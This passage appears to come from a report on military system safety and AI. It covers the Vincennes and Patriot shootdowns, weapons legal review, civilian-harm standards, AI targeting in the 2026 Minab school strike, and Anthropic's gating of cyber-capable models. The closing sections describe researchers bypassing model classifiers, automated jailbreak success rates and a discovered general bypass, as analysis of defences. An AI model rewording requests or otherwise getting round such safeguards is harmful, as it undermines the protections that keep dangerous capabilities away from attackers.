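The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, noting that it was at about 11,000 feet and that his ship had detected no fighter radar. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. On *Vincennes*, one officer jumped up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

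### What the investigators blamed, and what they left out

Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the Navy. He thought that stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. He called this "scenario fulfillment", a term from the medical officers who advised him for when people who expect an attack fit the evidence to that expectation. He also considered the simpler explanation that the sailor had confused altitude with range on his display, or had called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes.

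The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. He faulted the captain's air-warfare adviser, who could have checked the altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the error was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had started the gunfight and let an airliner fly into it. In a covering memorandum, the US Department of Defense told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure that he had reported.

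If Crowe was right, the crew's starting assumption mattered more than the altitude display, and a better display might not have saved the airliner. Standing orders told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to link this aircraft to the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came".

Both Crowe and Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Fogarty added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's information alone. But that information was hard to use. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, and the smaller consoles showed it as a number without indicating whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The officer who had to authorize the missiles was inexperienced and pressed the wrong buttons several times, and the console kept prompting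 him to select a weapon.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces such problems to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers reasonably objected that screen space was limited, operators might have too much to read, and the radar's beam made the calculation uncertain. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written specification in a single meeting of a few hours, and that the officers advising RCA had not operated such systems. The Navy's 153-page report does not mention RCA.

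Ding's better evidence is a congressional audit of Aegis testing, because the auditors finished their interviews before the shootdown, whereas interviews given decades later may be influenced by hindsight. The auditors found that crews could work out roughly where and when test threats would appear, so the tests did not show how well a crew would cope with an ambiguous target.

A later reconstruction offers another explanation for the reports that the airliner was descending. *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner as track 4474, but the computer switched to 4131, the number that *Sides* was using. Another ship then used 4474 for an American aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could have called up the American aircraft instead, which by this account was descending to land on a carrier. The Navy's timeline does record one operator selecting 4474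 for five seconds, a minute or two before the firing. Fogarty denied any confusion of tracks, but his denial covers only two aircraft sharing the number 4131 and doesn't address the reuse of 4474.

Ding also places *Vincennes* in Iranian territorial waters, although the crew's warnings to the airliner said the ship was in international waters. Some critics say Rogers created much of his own time pressure by pursuing the gunboats so aggressively.

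### Three Patriot accidents in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification-friend-or-foe query, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. US Central Command concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

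The British inquiry found several causes, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The computer recognized missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Because its criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the missiles Iraq actually had. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

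Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The aircraft should have been able to reply in an encrypted mode, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could check Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but having them would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

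Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The lock led the pilot to mistake the battery for an enemy missile site and fire a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. According to Ding, American pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to their aircraft.

About a week after that, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had studied how people use Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what happened. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before every shot. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

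The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find its target as it gets close and destroys it by collision. There was no ballistic missile, and the PAC-3 hit the F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

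The order to keep launchers on standby was intended to prevent another accident. As a result of it, however, telling a battery to get ready had the same effect as telling it to fire, at least if the battery was in automatic mode.

### Too much trust in the computer, and too little

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war the occasional mistake would have mattered less. Patriot works in much more crowded skies. The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, but its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident. Hawley says the Army then cut training and used less experienced crews.

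The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles in 2003. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same month, and Patriot shot down two of them. That was only one in every 20,500 flights, but it was two of Patriot's eleven engagements. To keep such mistakes to one engagement in ten, Patriot could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in all 41,000 flights. Many batteries could detect each flight, so the computers had millions of chances to misclassify one.

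Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The Army had encouraged this bias by teaching Patriot crews to trust the software. Few crew members knew enough about the system to question it, and they had little time to try. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with a person at the controls.

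*Vincennes* is a much weaker example of automation bias. The crew did rely too much on a single Mode II reading. But they also believed one another's mistaken altitude reports when the computer had the correct altitude, so teaching them to distrust computers would not have helped. They needed a display that made mistaken reports easy to notice.

### Does "worked as designed" hold up?

Nobody reported a fault in a missile's motor, warhead or guidance. The description fits *Vincennes* better than Patriot, because the Aegis radar and computer recorded the airliner correctly. In 2003 some equipment did fail. An analysis that looks for malfunctions would have caught some of the causes and missed others:

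| Cause | Did something malfunction? | Would a search for malfunctions find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's silent transponder | Yes | Yes, along with the missing cockpit warning |
| Poor performance of Mode 4 IFF across the force | Yes | Yes, and training exercises had already revealed it |
| The false missile track before the F/A-18's loss | Yes, though perhaps only when several radars operated close together | Only if testers tried that arrangement |
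| Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | No, the computer applied them correctly | No |
| IFF equipment on *Vincennes* that kept listening to the airfield | No, the operator had to move it by hand | No |
| No indication of climb or descent on the Aegis displays | No, the specification did not require one | No |
| The order to make launchers ready | No, the launchers obeyed it | No |

The first row shows how such an analysis can end too early. An investigator who stopped at the transponder would have a true explanation of the Tornado's loss and an obvious repair, but the computer would still classify the next friendly aircraft with a failed transponder as a missile if its flight path met the criteria.

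### Leveson's account of unsafe control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the theory behind STPA, the method that Mutuel recommends for the Army's AI systems. She treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer program or an organization, gives commands based on its understanding of the situation and needs feedback to keep that understanding accurate. If its understanding is wrong, a command can kill people even when every component carries it out correctly.

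An analyst using this approach on *Vincennes* would start with the command to fire, which is unsafe if the aircraft is an airliner, and then ask how the captain could come to believe it was not one. The answers include a misleading IFF reading, a track number that changes without an alert, an altitude he hears only second-hand, and a rule that labels the aircraft an enemy before anyone has identified it. The analyst would also ask how the airliner's pilot could correct the mistake. The ship gave some of its warnings on a military frequency. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civil distress channel, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

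For Patriot, the analyst would list "make launchers ready" as a command and ask when it would be dangerous. It would be dangerous, for example, when a battery is in automatic mode and the computer is tracking something that is not there. In a wider analysis, the analyst would include the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, and ask how reports of misidentified aircraft reached the people who could change the software and why those people had not acted.

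Some evidence suggests that people could have found these hazards before the accidents. According to Ding, operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in crew training. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the accidents, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened. People remember warnings more easily when they come true, and we can't tell from these examples how many others came to nothing. Hawley says that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur, but not when or how often.

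Hawley and Ding disagree about whether the accidents were avoidable. Hawley calls mistakes like these "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in complex systems. Ding thinks the term best fits the F/A-18 shootdown, because few people could have foreseen the false track. Most of the other problems were familiar, and the Army could have fixed them if it had involved operators before the design was settled. Ding expects military AI to carry similar risks, because it will also be software that contractors build for the armed forces.

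An objection to the systems approach is that it has no clear stopping point. Analysts can trace a missing arrow on a display back to RCA, then to the Navy's rules for buying software, and then to the officials who wrote them. They could also ask why the Navy sent an Aegis cruiser into such narrow waters. Crowe defended that decision because Iran had missiles on the coast that Aegis was best able to stop. He also called the shootdown a by-product of the Iran-Iraq war, which may be true but gives an engineer nothing to fix. If analysts blame everyone from the console operator to two governments, no particular person or organization has to act.

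One workable limit is to stop the analysis at the last organization that could have changed something and had a reason to. That would include RCA and the Navy's programme office, and leave out the war. This limit does not settle every case, because the Navy could also have kept the cruiser out of the strait. Somebody also chooses the boundaries of a fault tree, but engineers can usually agree that a branch ends at a part with a known failure rate. Analysts of control have no equivalent stopping point, so they have to explain why they stopped where they did.

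### What changed afterwards

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crist said he would correct the rule that treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft, and crew training with drones that imitate airliners. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which Jaffe had proposed more than a decade earlier. The defense secretary approved the recommendations with his officers' amendments, but his approval does not show that crews received better displays or made fewer mistakes with them.

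The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was making these changes. The changes address the fault in the aircraft, but the Americans were responsible for any change to the criteria in the Patriot computer.

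After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force took the strongest immediate measure by barring Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but they fired at nothing else either, so this is not evidence that they had become better at telling friend from enemy. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed stopping, but if it had, permission might have come too late, because there is often no time to ask. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force.

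The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army added oversight of firing decisions, taught crews to question the computer's classifications, and changed Patriot's software and displays. Hawley welcomes the admission that the system can be wrong, but he doubts that more supervision is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute. He would still keep a high level of automation for attacks by many missiles at once, which could overwhelm a crew.

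The evidence on whether these changes worked is discouraging. By 2017 the Army had not made training much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

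## Legal review of intended effects and the civilian harm amendment, 1974 to 2026

Safety engineers leave lawyers to decide what a weapon may lawfully do to the people it is meant to hit. Better displays and longer training might have saved the aircraft shot down in 1988 and 2003, but they would not answer that question. In October 1974 the Pentagon issued an instruction requiring a weapons review, a legal examination of whether a new weapon and its intended use comply with the law of war.

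Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, made such reviews mandatory for the states that joined it. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. Shanahan notes in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that the country reviews its weapons anyway. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to bring AI into intelligence work. He says that lawyers stay involved throughout a weapon's life, and that a sensitive case occasionally needs the president's approval.

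### What a weapons reviewer asks

Every weapon causes suffering, so a reviewer asks whether the weapon under review causes suffering that serves no military purpose. Fragments that X-rays cannot detect are a standard example. They make a wound harder to treat, but they do not put a soldier out of action any faster than metal ones. A 1980 treaty bans weapons that injure mainly with such fragments. An ordinary high-explosive bomb passes this test, however terrible the injuries, because its blast and fragments also destroy military targets.

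The reviewer also asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its user cannot direct it at a particular military target. Japan's balloon bombs of the Second World War would fail this test, because they drifted across the Pacific and came down wherever the wind took them. A precise missile passes even if it hits the wrong building, because the crew could have aimed it at the right one.

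Finally, a treaty may ban the whole class of weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Britain has joined the convention against cluster munitions and the United States has not, so a cluster bomb that passes an American legal review could fail a British one.

A reviewer answers these questions for the weapon's normal, expected use. Commanders have separate duties each time they attack. They must take feasible steps to verify that the target is military, and they must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Dropping a bomb on a crowded market is still illegal even if the bomb passed its review.

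### A safe, lawful missile that picks out civilians

Suppose a company offers the Army a small guided missile. Its fuze meets the one-in-a-million limit and its warhead is ordinary high explosive. Its software chooses targets from camera images. The software recognizes 90 percent of enemy fighters but also labels 5 percent of civilians as fighters. The table shows what it would do with 1,000 people in view.

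| Where the Army uses it | Fighters present | Fighters marked as targets | Civilians marked as targets | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trench line | 950 | 855 | 2 or 3 | 0.3 percent |
| Town near the front | 50 | 45 | 47 or 48 | 51 percent |
| City far from the front | 5 | 4 or 5 | About 50 | 92 percent |

The safety board could approve this missile because it reviews guidance only up to safe separation. A legal reviewer could approve it too, since no treaty bans it and an army on the trench line can direct it at fighters. A careful reviewer would ask for the error rate and might restrict the missile to the front. But a commander who later uses it in a city may know only that it passed both reviews and worked well in the trenches.

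Real software can do much worse than this. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven, by then a working military system, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old for this technology. They also cover objects of every kind, so they do not measure how often the software would mistake a civilian for a fighter.

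### Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E

The Pentagon tried to involve safety engineers in this problem through its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the plan on 25 August 2022, according to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023). One of its tasks was to amend MIL-STD-882E by the end of September 2023. Hales reports that the working group had a draft in June, and the department issued Change 1 on 27 September.

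The amended foreword adds "mitigating risk of civilian harm" to the department's commitment to protect its personnel from accidents. It also lists civilian harm planners among the specialists who should use the standard.

Change 1 defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects "resulting from military operations during the conduct of hostilities". The definition covers deaths that a commander foresees and accepts, such as those of civilians living beside a barracks, because it does not include the words "unplanned" or "unintentional". It also covers, "to the extent practicable", damage to the services that civilians depend on. DeLuca and Vega give clean water, food and electricity as examples.

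The third addition has the most practical effect. It adds civilian harm requirements to the examples of requirements that engineers must identify for a weapon, put in its specification and pass on to suppliers. The examples also include requirements for insensitive munitions.

Hales does not list the definitions of hazard and mishap among the amendments, so they appear to be unchanged. That limits the effect of Change 1, because the duty to rate a risk and have an official accept it applies only to hazards. The Pentagon can require a programme to meet a limit on civilian harm. Without such a requirement already in place, an engineer who expects a weapon to kill civilians when it works as planned has no duty to rate that risk, and no official has to accept it.

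One argument for keeping the old definitions is that the missile's designers could not honestly put a single probability in the risk matrix. The missile in the example is nearly harmless to civilians in one place and disastrous in another, and its designers do not decide where it is used. But they could report a separate figure for each setting, and the Army could then decide which settings to allow.

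### Render safe, abort and scalable yield

The action plan named three features that safety reviews of future weapons should consider. None of them appears in the amended passages that Hales reproduces, so a designer who reads only those passages would not learn which features the Pentagon meant.

Render-safe features make an unexploded munition harmless, for example with a fuze that loses the power to fire. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of their 2026 war with Iran. If they had used one bomb per target, each with a reliability of 0.995, they would have left about 65 live bombs where farmers and children could find them.

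A pre-planned abort lets the crew divert or disable a weapon after launch if civilians come into view. It is most useful on a missile that flies for many minutes. The abort requires a dependable radio link, and an enemy able to imitate the signal could use it to protect every target. Designers therefore face another version of the always/never problem.

Scalable yield lets the crew choose a smaller explosion, but the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure shrinks only with the cube root of the charge. Cutting the explosive to one eighth halves that distance and reduces the affected area to a quarter. Fragments may still fly much farther.

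All three features help a crew that wants to spare civilians and knows, or soon learns, where they are. They do little to protect civilians the crew has mistaken for the enemy.

### What became of the civilian harm programme

Austin approved a permanent instruction in December 2023 to carry out the plan. A standards catalogue still lists that instruction, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), as active, but much of the staff behind it has gone. Congress had directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise on standards, train investigators and promote weapon features that spare civilians. Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, sharply reduced the center's size, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

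The cuts ended the centre's work on no-strike lists, the Pentagon's records of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon had known the list was out of date. Change 1 depends on someone supplying requirements for engineers to follow, so losing these staff weakens it even though its wording remains in force.

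### Directive 3000.09

Autonomous weapons have a stricter procedure that covers safety, testing and law together. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, applies to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves and to semi-autonomous ones, and bans neither. Senior Pentagon officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, unless it is in an exempt category. Shanahan stresses that these reviews are in addition to the ordinary ones.

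The directive requires designers to build in system safety and protection against tampering and hacking. Testers must look for "unintended engagements", which would include attacks on the civilians marked by the missile software described above. The people who approve the weapon should therefore see its error rate alongside the lawyers' opinion. They must also be satisfied that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that critics consider too vague.

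Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that only recommends targets. Suppose the company takes its image software out of the missile and sells it as a program that displays suggested targets to an officer. The error rate is the same, but the directive's reviews no longer apply, because a person decides whether to fire. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this relies too much on a person who has little time to check the program's suggestions.

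They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such programs, name one person accountable for each attack and require a legal review of the software. Shanahan also wants thorough testing of programs that help plan attacks. But he suggests the military might tolerate more risk from these programs than from weapons, which is hard to justify if officers rarely reject the programs' advice. Directive 3000.09 was still the main American policy on lethal autonomy when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote, after the start of the Iran war.

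### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had phoned parents asking them to fetch their children early, and some families were still on their way. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

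A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, according to Just Security. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite images show that by 2016 it had its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target.

One American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

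There were later chances to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that three sources told CNN officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. American forces also have an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here. After the strike, analysts would normally have reviewed all the imagery to establish what had happened, but Egypt Independent reports that this review had not begun by early July.

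This is close to the case of the school still listed as a barracks, which fits the standard's definitions awkwardly. A fuze engineer or a weapons reviewer would have found no fault with the missiles. The legal question is whether the people who planned the attack did enough to verify the target. Under Change 1, the deaths are plainly civilian harm, but improving the missile would not have prevented them. Engineers could have helped by connecting the databases. In October 2024, 16 months before the strike, DeLuca and Vega had listed database systems for no-strike lists among the contributions engineers could make.

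### Did AI cause the strike?

The Pentagon used AI in the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System identified high-priority targets and helped match weapons to them. The system, supplied by Palantir, combines intelligence and helps plan attacks, and at the time it included Anthropic's model Claude. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

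Accounts differ on AI's part in the school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officers and people familiar with the bombing, who said the base had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled by hand over many years. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites already known to it, like the base. These sources thought AI might have prevented the strike, because image software can compare old and new satellite photographs, and a simple internet search would have found the school.

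Six months later, Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report that the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed excessive trust in AI as well as outdated intelligence and late updates to satellite images. Both accounts can be true. People may have put the school on the list and failed to remove it, and others may then have skipped a check because the software presented the target as ready to strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence but turned it into decisions faster and left less opportunity to verify it.

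The old database entry is the best-supported cause, because several independent reports agree on it and it explains the strike without any AI. There is less evidence that people trusted AI too much. The public does not know whether Maven recommended or ranked this building, what it displayed to the people who approved the attack, or whether they would have looked harder without it. Maven's poor scores at recognizing objects do not help answer these questions, since the building was where the database said it was.

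Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "a human made that final call, not Claude", in remarks quoted by Amnesty International USA. This statement covers who authorized the attack, but not how much the software influenced that person.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in AI tools, and so do not get them. The requirements clause in Change 1 gives the Pentagon a way to request these features.

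### Pressure from Congress

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. It had accepted responsibility and given details within a month after a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. President Donald Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had hit the school. In July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon how analysts can report doubts about a target and why the school had stayed on the list for years. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report.

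A separate Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. It would require a safety, testing and legal review before development and another before fielding. Approval would last three years, and the Pentagon would have to monitor changes in how and where troops use the system. That would help with the missile that worked in the trenches and was then used in a city. However, a senior official could temporarily waive the updated legal review during a conflict, when troops are likely to start using a system somewhere new.

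The bill would cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, which seems to bring in programs such as Maven. But it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a lawyer could argue that this exempts a program that recommends targets. The bill also sorts AI capabilities by what would happen if they failed "to act as designed". A program falls in the higher category if it uses protected personal data or if its failure would severely damage the mission. That test does not mention civilian deaths, and a program that passed on an outdated database entry would have acted as designed. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

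## Controlling access to dangerous AI capabilities, 2024 to 2026

Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09 apply to weapons that a government develops or buys for its own armed forces. An AI company sells one model to millions of strangers and has to decide which of them may use the model's dangerous abilities. Capability gating means limiting those abilities to certain users or certain conditions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

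In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

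### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both run on the same model but differ in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses for signs of misuse. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens when they detect distillation, the bulk collection of a model's answers to train a rival. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the cybersecurity safeguards but not the biology ones.

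### The export directive of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The export control directive arrived in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 on a Friday evening and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

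The government cited national security. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the concern in any detail. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. It also argued that if every finding this narrow justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

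On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

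Only Anthropic's side of the dispute is public in any detail. The quick reversal fits Anthropic's claim that the finding was minor, but it could also mean that the weakness was real and the new classifier fixed it.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass was. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4. A bypass's score depends on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes and how easily others could obtain it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0.

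Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The June finding would also score zero if Anthropic is right about the other models, so the scale supports the company's position in the dispute. Measuring against existing tools is still reasonable, because blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

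### Reading a request instead of sensing a launch

A classifier, like a fuze, is meant to block a dangerous capability until certain conditions are met. A fuze relies on physical evidence from two independent environments that an accident is unlikely to reproduce, but a classifier relies only on the conversation, in which a user can write anything.

Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse all help with ransomware and to help anyone fix a known bug. Breaking into a network to test its defences, which security firms do for clients every day, falls between these extremes. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request cannot establish either. A user's statement that the network's owner has agreed is what fuze engineers call an event, not an environment. Anthropic therefore blocks this whole category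 of work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

Dangerous work is also hard to distinguish from legitimate research in biology. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5.

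People can also reword a request after a classifier refuses it, whereas permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, allow only a few wrong entries. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-5.5 flags a defender's request and suggests rephrasing it. That helps a professional whom the system has misjudged, but it also gives an attacker another try. Anthropic keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

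Anthropic combines several safeguards, including training the model to refuse, classifiers and later analysis of how people use it. These safeguards may not fail independently, because a convincing false story could get past both the model and the classifier, which rely on the same text. Fuze engineers would call that a common-cause failure. Analysts who review a month of a customer's traffic have evidence that isn't available from a single request.

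A Fable 5 user whose request is wrongly blocked still gets an answer from a weaker model, so a false alarm does less harm than in a fuze, where it makes the bomb a dud. That makes it easier for Anthropic to justify what it calls a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose to catch more of the harmful ones.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it published several tests of whether the model's safeguards let harmful cyber requests through. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives the figures for the test that used an automated attacker.

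| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offensive tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | All blocked |
| Single harmful requests, some using one of 30 public bypass techniques | None answered |
| Automated attacker with 400 turns, able to restart when blocked | 5.4 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6 percent on Opus 4.8 |
| More than 1,000 hours of testing by outsiders seeking a reward | No bypass that worked for a wide range of attacks |

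If every attack had the same independent 5.4 percent chance, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. That overstates the danger, because most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more complex and realistic ones. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a general bypass in a brief initial test. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a reward programme for an earlier Claude model had already uncovered a general bypass, which Anthropic fixed, and the company expects people to find more.

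Wrongly blocked requests are harder to count. Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure includes correct blocks. If the safeguards interrupted 4 percent of sessions and one session in 10,000 were malicious, a million sessions would include 100 malicious ones. The safeguards would interrupt 40,000 sessions, and at least 39,900 of those would be harmless.

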